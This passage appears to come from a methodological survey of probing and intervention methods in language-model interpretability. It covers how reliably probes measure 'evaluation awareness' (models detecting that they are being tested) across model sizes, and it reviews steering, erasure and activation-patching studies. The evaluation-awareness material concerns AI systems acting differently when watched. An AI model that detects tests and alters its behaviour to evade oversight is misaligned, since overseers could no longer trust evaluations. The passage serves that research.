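| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher would report that awareness grows with size if they happened to describe ordinary use as an agent's task, and that it shrinks if they described it as a private chat. Of the correlations for all 36 pairs, 21 were positive and 15 negative, and the results of both earlier studies fall within the range of these correlations.

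Correlations over four models are usually too noisy to mean much, so these might have differed by chance. To check, Noël split the 400 prompts in half and computed each pair's trend separately on each half. The two sets of trends correlated at 0.78. So the trend a given wording produces is fairly repeatable on new test prompts, although it may not hold for other models.

### Why more test prompts barely help

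Only 0.8% of the variance in the scores came from lasting differences between the models. Much of the rest came from models responding differently to the same change of wording. Suppose model A scores 0.20 and model B scores 0.10 with one pair of introductions, and the scores swap with another pair. More test prompts would measure all four scores more precisely, but which model ranked higher would still depend on the pair used.

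Psychologists use a reliability coefficient for this kind of problem, for instance when several examiners mark the same students. It runs from 0 to 1 and estimates how much of the difference between models' scores would persist if someone repeated the study with new introductions and new test prompts. For $k$ pairs of introductions and $n$ blocks of test prompts,

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{V_{\text{model}}}{V_{\text{model}} + E}, \qquad E = \frac{V_{\text{intro}}}{k} + \frac{V_{\text{prompt}}}{n} + \frac{V_{\text{rest}}}{kn}$$

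Here $V_{\text{model}}$ is the variance between the models' long-run averages, and $E$ is the error. $V_{\text{intro}}$ measures how differently the models respond to a change of introduction, $V_{\text{prompt}}$ does the same for test prompts, and $V_{\text{rest}}$ is the remaining variance. Wording that raises every model's score equally doesn't appear in the formula, because it leaves the ranking unchanged.

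The reliability was 0.018 with one pair of introductions, the number used in the published studies. Unlimited test prompts would remove the last two terms of $E$ but would not change $V_{\text{intro}}$, so the reliability would rise only to 0.021. This implies that $V_{\text{intro}}$ is about 47 times as large as $V_{\text{model}}$. Unlimited introductions with the same test prompts would raise the reliability to 0.541.

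Even 0.541 is well below 0.80, a conventional standard. Noël calculates that about nine pairs would be enough for 0.80 if the models really differed as much as the published scores suggest. With the much smaller differences that Noël measured between the Qwen2.5 models, no number of introductions would be enough without more test prompts.

### A direction without content

Noël also asked how well a direction unrelated to evaluation would score. The published direction is the difference between the activations for the two answers, averaged over about 200 questions. The control reverses the sign of this difference for randomly chosen questions before averaging, so that whatever the differences share about testing mostly cancels out. Unlike the permutation test above, this control scrambles the labels used to build the direction and keeps the real labels for scoring it.

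The control reached between 70% and 116% of the published score across four of Manek's Qwen models, each tested with two prompt formats, and exceeded it in two of the eight cases. One model clearly beat its control with the first format and two others did with the second, but none did with both.

An arbitrary direction can do this well because the two classes of test prompts differ in so many ways. A bag-of-words classifier separated them with an AUROC of 0.993. If $\delta$ is the difference between the average activations of the classes and $\Sigma$ the covariance within them, a random direction separates them by about

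$$d'^2 \approx \frac{\lVert \delta \rVert^2}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}$$

where $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the total variance within the classes. At a single layer, this predicts an average AUROC of 0.57, and Noël measured 0.60. Ignoring the sign and taking the best layer then raise the score further.

### Which claims stood

The scaling trend reported by Chaudhary and colleagues passed the only check Noël could run on it. Subtracting the score expected from choosing the best layer lowered the correlation only from +0.600 to +0.561. Layer selection accounted for about 30% of a typical score, but the amount was similar in small and large models. The check doesn't test whether the trend would hold with different wording or also appear with a content-free direction.

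Manek's claim that the best layer moves with model size did not hold up when Noël resampled the test prompts. The best layer typically moved across 26% of the model's depth, and in one case across 83%. Many layers had almost the same score, so small changes in the data changed which one scored highest. The best layer may still move with size, but we can't tell from these data.

One of the two trends has another problem. Two of the released data files seem to have layers and test prompts swapped, and the sign of the published trend depends on which arrangement the researchers intended. Noël has asked them about it.

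Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, suggest another reason that one score per model may be misleading. When six models explained in writing why a prompt looked like a test, those with fewer than 5 billion parameters relied almost entirely on format and artificial-looking details, while those with 8 to 12 billion relied more on context. If the explanations reflect what the models detect, a trend in scores across model sizes compares different things in small and large models.

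Noël's main figures come from one set of test prompts and four models from a single family, each with at most 7 billion parameters. Noël also wrote the introductions, and a more varied set produces more variance, so the models' 0.8% share of the variance partly reflects how much the introductions differ. Repeating the experiment on Qwen3 and OLMo-2, with models of up to 32 billion parameters, again gave trends in both directions. But the models' share of the variance rose to 3.2% in Qwen3 and 13.1% in OLMo-2, and 83% of the trends in OLMo-2 were positive. Awareness may well grow with size in some families, but a single pair of introductions is poor evidence either way.

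### What to fix in advance and what to report

Before looking at any test scores, the researcher should write down:

- which models to include, and the grounds for leaving any out;
- the rule for choosing the layer, the tokens and the pooling method;
- the chat template, the treatment of blank tokens and the maximum prompt length;
- the measure of success, and the result that would count against the claim.

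Noël had planned to call the trends repeatable if their signs agreed across the two halves of the test prompts at least 75% of the time, but they agreed only 70% of the time. Noël then tested only the quarter of the pairs with the steepest trends, using a 90% threshold. Those pairs passed, but Noël later withdrew the test because it had been chosen after seeing the data. The conclusion now rests on the correlation between the halves, with its original threshold.

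Wording needs different treatment, because fixing one introduction in advance only hides how much the score varies with the wording. The researcher should write roughly ten pairs of introductions, each with one describing an evaluation and one describing ordinary use, then combine every evaluation introduction with every ordinary-use introduction and publish the score for each combination. When a preprocessing choice has no obvious right answer, the researcher should likewise publish the score for each option. The researcher should also publish the scores at all layers, how far the best layer moves when the test prompts are resampled, how much the scores vary across random seeds, and the score of a content-free direction put through the same procedure.

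## Testing whether the model uses the information

If a probe's score holds up under all the checks so far, the activations contain the information, but the model may still not use it. Fine-tuning a model to report when it learned a name, as in *Fresh in memory*, doesn't show that the model already used the information, because the fine-tuning may have taught it to. The direct test is to change the activations while the model runs and see whether its output changes.

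### Four ways to change an activation

The simplest intervention projects out a direction. If $w$ is a direction of length one,

$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$$

sets the activation's coordinate along $w$ to zero and leaves everything perpendicular to $w$ alone. If the coordinate is usually around 50, zero is itself an abnormal value, so some researchers set it to its average by replacing $w \cdot h$ with $w \cdot (h - \mu)$, where $\mu$ is the average activation.

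After the directions that one probe uses are projected out, a new probe can often still predict the label, because other directions carry it too. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) therefore repeats the process of fitting a probe and projecting out the directions it uses. It stops when a new probe's accuracy is less than one percentage point above the accuracy of always guessing the most common label.

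*LEACE* (2023) erases all the linear information at once. It proves that no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss, exactly when every class has the same average activation. The smallest change that makes the averages equal is

$$h' = h - W^{+} P\, W (h - \mu)$$

Here $W$ rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, $P$ keeps only the part that correlates with the label, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that $P$ covers at most one direction for a yes/no label. Elazar and colleagues' procedure removed 36 directions for one such label.

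The guarantee doesn't cover AUROC. Suppose that after erasure the positive examples score 1, 1 and −2 on some direction and the negative examples all score 0. Both classes average 0, but the AUROC is 0.67. Nonlinear information can also survive erasure, and the rest of the network could use it because it is nonlinear too.

Steering adds a direction, with a strength $\alpha$ that the researcher chooses:

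$$h' = h + \alpha w$$

The fourth method, activation swapping or patching, runs the model on input A, stores an activation, and puts it into a run on input B. Researchers can swap the whole activation or only its coordinate along one direction:

$$h'_B = h_B + (w \cdot h_A - w \cdot h_B)\,w$$

| Intervention | If behaviour changes | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Project out one direction | The model relied on something along that direction | Other directions may carry the same information |
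| Erase all linear information | The model relied on the label or something correlated with it | Nonlinear traces may remain, or later layers may recompute the information |
| Add a direction | The direction can influence the output, but the model may not normally use it | The layer, strength or direction may be wrong |
| Swap activations | Something that differs between the inputs matters at that point | Other tokens or layers may carry the information too |

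### Removing grammar from BERT

Elazar and colleagues removed grammatical properties from BERT's last layer and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed equal numbers of random directions. With nothing removed, BERT was about 94% accurate.

| Property | Directions removed, of 768 | Probe accuracy before removal | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
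|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Detailed parts of speech | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Broad parts of speech | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Types of name | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

A probe could tell whether a word started a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the more common answer. Removing this information did not hurt the model's performance. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removal hurt performance.

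But in this experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, removing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.5%. BERT may therefore make slight use of phrase starts when it has to guess the word. The result for grammatical relations is also hard to interpret, because removing 738 of 768 directions leaves so little of the activation that even removing random directions nearly destroys the model's performance.

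A second control tests whether removing the label also removed other information. Elazar and colleagues gave the true label back as an extra input and retrained the output layer. For broad parts of speech, accuracy recovered from 61.9% to 97.3%, so the missing label could account for the drop in accuracy. For grammatical relations, it reached only 73.8%, so the procedure had removed other useful information too. This control can't detect a confound that always agrees with the label, because restoring the label also restores the confound.

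### Random directions and general damage

Any large enough change to the activations will affect the output. A steering experiment therefore needs random directions of the same length as the direction being tested, as controls, and some measure of whether the model still works normally.

*Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) used both. For each layer of the small model Qwen 3.5-2B, Srivastav computed the main directions along which activations vary and picked the one that best separated English from Chinese sentences. To steer the model, Srivastav shifted activations along this direction by a multiple of the average distance between the two languages.

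At layer 18, adding five times that distance to English prompts made 99.4% of the output characters Chinese, compared with 2.7% for random directions of equal length. Steering in the opposite direction cut the share of Chinese characters from 89.0% to 0.1%, while random directions left it at 86.6%. In the late layers of Llama-3.2-1B, however, random directions also made the output drift into the other language, so a control from one model or layer may not hold for another.

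The share of Chinese characters would have been misleading by itself. Steering the last layer made almost all the outputChinese, but the text tended to become repetitive. Srivastav therefore also measured repetition and looked for settings that changed the language without this problem. Steering layer 17 by three times the average distance produced 94.9% Chinese characters with a repetition rate of 0.043.

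The projection results show that a null result from one layer can mislead. Projecting out the axis in the early or middle layers had no effect on Chinese prompts, and the output stayed 89.0% Chinese. Projecting it out in the last layer reduced this to 17.6%. Someone who had tried only a middle layer might have concluded that the model didn't use the axis. More likely, later layers recovered the language from other directions or other tokens.

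### Checking that the method can work

A null result is weak evidence unless the same method can change the behaviour when it should. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, specified such a check in advance, and their method failed it. They studied Qwen3.5-4B as it reasoned in writing about several candidate answers. Just before the model named a wrong candidate, a probe could identify that candidate 96.6% of the time but the model's final answer only 22.1% of the time, close to chance.

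To test whether the model used the information the probes read, the researchers steered layer 20 in the direction that most increased a probe's score for a chosen candidate. As a check, they first steered at the point where the model writes its final answer, which changed none of 400 answers. Steering elsewhere in the reasoning changed the next token in 20 of 400 cases, so the intervention did affect the model, but it couldn't do what the experiment required. They judged the steering result uninterpretable and drew no conclusion from it.

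Han and colleagues then tried a full swap as an exploratory test. They took the activation from just before the model named one candidate and inserted it where the model was about to name another. The model named the swapped-in candidate in 70.0% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the activation came from a random position. When the activation came from another mention of the original candidate, the model still named that candidate 98.2% of the time, so the effect depended on which candidate the activation came from.

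Han and colleagues raise the main objection themselves, which is that the swap was almost bound to work because the whole activation just before a name has to contain whatever the later layers need to produce that name. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases with the swap, compared with 0.3% without it. This suggests that the next name and the final answer are largely separate, but Han and colleagues had not decided beforehand how small a change would count as no effect.

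### Medical errors that steering did not correct

Doubt can remain even when the method check passes. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied medical exam questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly in at least 60% of its attempts, and called the model's errors on these questions "overthinking". A probe distinguished these errors from others with 71.6% accuracy. This is a weak signal, since always guessing the more common class would be 66.7% accurate.

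Liu tried 29 ways of steering the model away from such errors, varying the direction, layer, strength and number of directions. None reliably improved accuracy on 1,273 test questions. The main version changed accuracy by −0.2 percentage points (95% interval −2.8 to +2.4). Steering was strong enough to change 38% to 56% of the answers in three conditions that Liu examined more closely.

To check the method, Liu used the same code to steer the model's refusals, and it worked (p = 0.008, one-sided). This rules out a programming error. But refusing is a much simpler behaviour than diagnosing a patient, so the check doesn't show that adding a fixed direction could ever correct a chain of medical reasoning.

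The model may still use the direction even if intervening on it doesn't correct the errors. When Liu projected out the difference of means between correct answers and overthinking errors, accuracy fell by 3.6 points, while projecting out ten random directions raised it by an average of 0.3 points. Liu can't tell whether the direction overlaps with information the model needs for medical reasoning or is part of that reasoning. The evidence for either is somewhat fragile, because accuracy fell by only 2.1 points (p = 0.12) when Liu rescaled the activations first.

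Timing may explain part of the failure. The probe read the end of the response. Another probe, which read the end of the question before the model had written anything, scored only 54.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. The signal therefore develops mostly as the model writes, and the model may already have made the mistake by the time a probe can read the signal.

### Removing a truth direction

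In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found a direction that affects a model's answers. They told Gemma-2-9B to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly, and used Bürger and colleagues' method to compute a truth direction from both affirmative and negated statements. Despite the instruction, this direction separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. Projecting it out at layer 20 flipped 18.1% of the model's answers.

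To see which parts of the direction mattered, they used a sparse autoencoder to split the activation into learned features. The table shows the effect of removing 16 of the 16,384 features, for different ways of choosing the 16.

| What they removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| The whole truth direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features that the probe reads and the output is sensitive to | 12.1% |
| 16 features most closely aligned with the probe | 6.8% |
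| 16 random features | 0.7% |

Removing the features in the second row had two thirds of the effect of removing the whole direction. The random features are a weak control, because most features in a sparse autoencoder are inactive on any given input, and removing an inactive feature changes nothing. The features in the third row are a better control. They accounted for 13.9% of the activation's length, compared with 5.7% for the features in the second row, but removing them flipped fewer answers.

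The features most closely aligned with the probe did poorly because alignment doesn't measure whether a feature is active. When Tiwari and colleagues chose 16 features by how much they contributed to the probe's score, removing them flipped 17.6% of answers. So the probe could be used to identify the features that mattered, as long as the selection accounted for their activity.

The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, which Tiwari and colleagues treat as evidence that the removal did no general damage. This test is lenient, since a model that always answered "False" would also pass. When they removed the 16 features in the second row on 800 statements, 86 of the 90 answers that flipped went from "True" to "False". The model had originally answered "True" 710 times, so there were more of those answers to flip, but they also flipped at a higher rate (12%, compared with 4% of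 the "False" answers).

Removing the features didn't make the model more honest either. The share of factually correct answers fell from 40.3% to 33.0%, so the model more often obeyed the instruction to answer incorrectly. Tiwari and colleagues explain that the features carry evidence that a statement is true, so removing them biases the model towards "False". Removing a feature that simply pushes the model to say "True" would have much the same effect.

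### Steering along a confounded direction

An intervention can show that a direction matters without showing what it represents. Suppose a probe's direction mixes a feature $t$ for the target with a feature $c$ for a confound, so that $w = at + bc$. Steering then adds both:

$$h' = h + \alpha a\,t + \alpha b\,c$$

If the confound affects the model's behaviour, steering will change the behaviour even if the target feature does nothing.

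A probe meant to detect whether a chat model is being tested might instead detect multiple-choice format. Adding the probe's direction could then make the model's answers shorter and more cautious, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model behaves more cautiously when it detects a test. The experiment would still pass all three controls: random directions would have no such effect, the answers would remain fluent, and the method would clearly be able to change behaviour. Truth probes that actually track compliance carry the same risk. Erasure does too. As Elazar and colleagues note, a word's position in a sentence correlates with its grammatical role, so removing information about one may remove some information about the other.

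To test the confound as well, the researcher can build a direction for format alone, steer with it at the same strength, and compare the results. The researcher can also subtract the format direction from the direction for being tested, as Li and Kim did for plausibility and grammar, and steer with what is left. It also helps to measure a behaviour for which the two explanations make different predictions. Steering with a direction for being tested should make the model more likely to say that it is being tested, even in a free-form conversation, and there is no obvious reason why a direction for multiple-choice format would have that effect.

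### An illusion in activation swapping

Confounds aren't the only way for a direction to mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that swapping along a direction can have the expected effect even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input $x$ to its output, using three hidden numbers:

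$$h = (x,\,0,\,x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x$$

Only the third number carries information from the input to the output. The first varies with the input but has no connection to the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

Now take an input of 1, with $h = (1,0,1)$, and replace its coordinate along the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ with the coordinate from an input of 5. This adds 2 to each of the first two numbers, so the activation becomes $(3,2,1)$ and the output becomes $2\cdot 2 + 1 = 5$. The swap takes the difference between the inputs from the disconnected first number and uses it to switch on the dormant second number, which makes it falsely appear that the direction carries the input to the output.

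This matters for probes because a probe could read the input perfectly from this direction, and intervening on the direction can change the output in the right way, even though the network doesn't normally use it.

Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. One test sentence begins with Mary and John going to the store and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", which the model should complete with "Mary". They swapped activations between sentences that differed only in the order of the two names at the start, and searched for directions that would make the model prefer "John". They searched both an MLP, a block inside a layer that processes each token separately, and the residual stream, the running total to which all the blocks add their results. A value of 100% in the middle column means that the model no longer prefers the correct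 name on average.

| What they swapped | Loss of preference for the correct name | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The single direction in the MLP had a much larger effect than the whole MLP activation, which is suspicious in itself. Removing the part of the direction that cannot influence the MLP's output also eliminated most of the effect. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect, as we would expect if the model uses it.

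### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Several of them had developed the method that Makelov and colleagues used to find these directions. They argue that a sound direction can also fail the test. In the three-number network, the direction $(0,0,1)$ carries the input to the output. When they removed its disconnected part and repeated the swap from 5 into 1, the output was 1.8, so 80% of the effect had disappeared.

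That figure depends on the direction's length. Removing part of the direction shortens it, and Wu and colleagues did not rescale it. If we rescale it to length one, as the swapping formula requires, the output is 5 again. But the supposedly illusory direction also gives 5 after the same treatment, so the test can't distinguish the two directions in this network under either calculation. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction is artificial in the toy example, because rotating the hidden numbers swaps the roles of the two directions. Their argument relies on GPT-2, where the MLP and the residual stream are separate parts of the model.

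Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers, which they regard as a null result. The loss of preference can look large even when nothing important changes. For example, if the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, about half of the preference is gone, but the answer is the same. Makelov and colleagues had already answered this kind of objection. They pointed out that several parts of a model often contribute to the same task, so a part that reliably removes half of the preference matters even if it can't flip the answer alone.

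Makelov and colleagues ran a second experiment on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, fitting each direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reasonably object that such a direction may work only for that pair. Researchers should fit a direction on many examples and test it on new ones, as they would with a probe.

The two groups' measurements agree more closely than their conclusions do. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search for directions in GPT-2, intervening on the residual stream flipped about 70% of answers, while intervening on the MLP flipped 4%. A direction found by searching for an effect therefore needs further evidence that the model uses it, such as a comparison with the effect of swapping the whole component and a count of how many answers change.

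### Syntax probes and grammatical performance

An easier test requires no intervention. If models rely on the grammatical structure that probes recover, models with better probe scores should also make better grammatical judgements. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) checked this in 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters. Their probes reconstructed which words in a sentence depend on which. They measured grammatical performance with BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs such as "The guests who conceal every waiter donate" and the same sentence ending in "donates". A model passes if it gives the grammatical version a higher probability.

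None of the three kinds of syntax probe significantly predicted overall performance. Two of them significantly predicted performance on one of the 13 grammatical phenomena, agreement between pronouns and the nouns they refer to. But a control probe that measured only similarity in word meaning also predicted performance on one phenomenon, irregular word forms, so an isolated success may be a coincidence.

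A comparison of 32 models can easily miss a moderate relationship. For the first probe, the published fit corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.1 to 0.6. The results within each model are more convincing. Agarwal and colleagues selected four difficult sentence types and checked whether the probe found the link that matters for the judgement, such as the one between "guests" and "donate". For three of the four types, in most models, the probe's success at finding the link matched the model's success on the sentence pair only 40% to 60% of the time.

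This is still a correlation, and a model could use grammatical information that these probes don't recover. But it does mean that a high syntax-probe score is a poor predictor of how well a model handles grammar, which is a separate question from whether the model uses the information the probe recovers.
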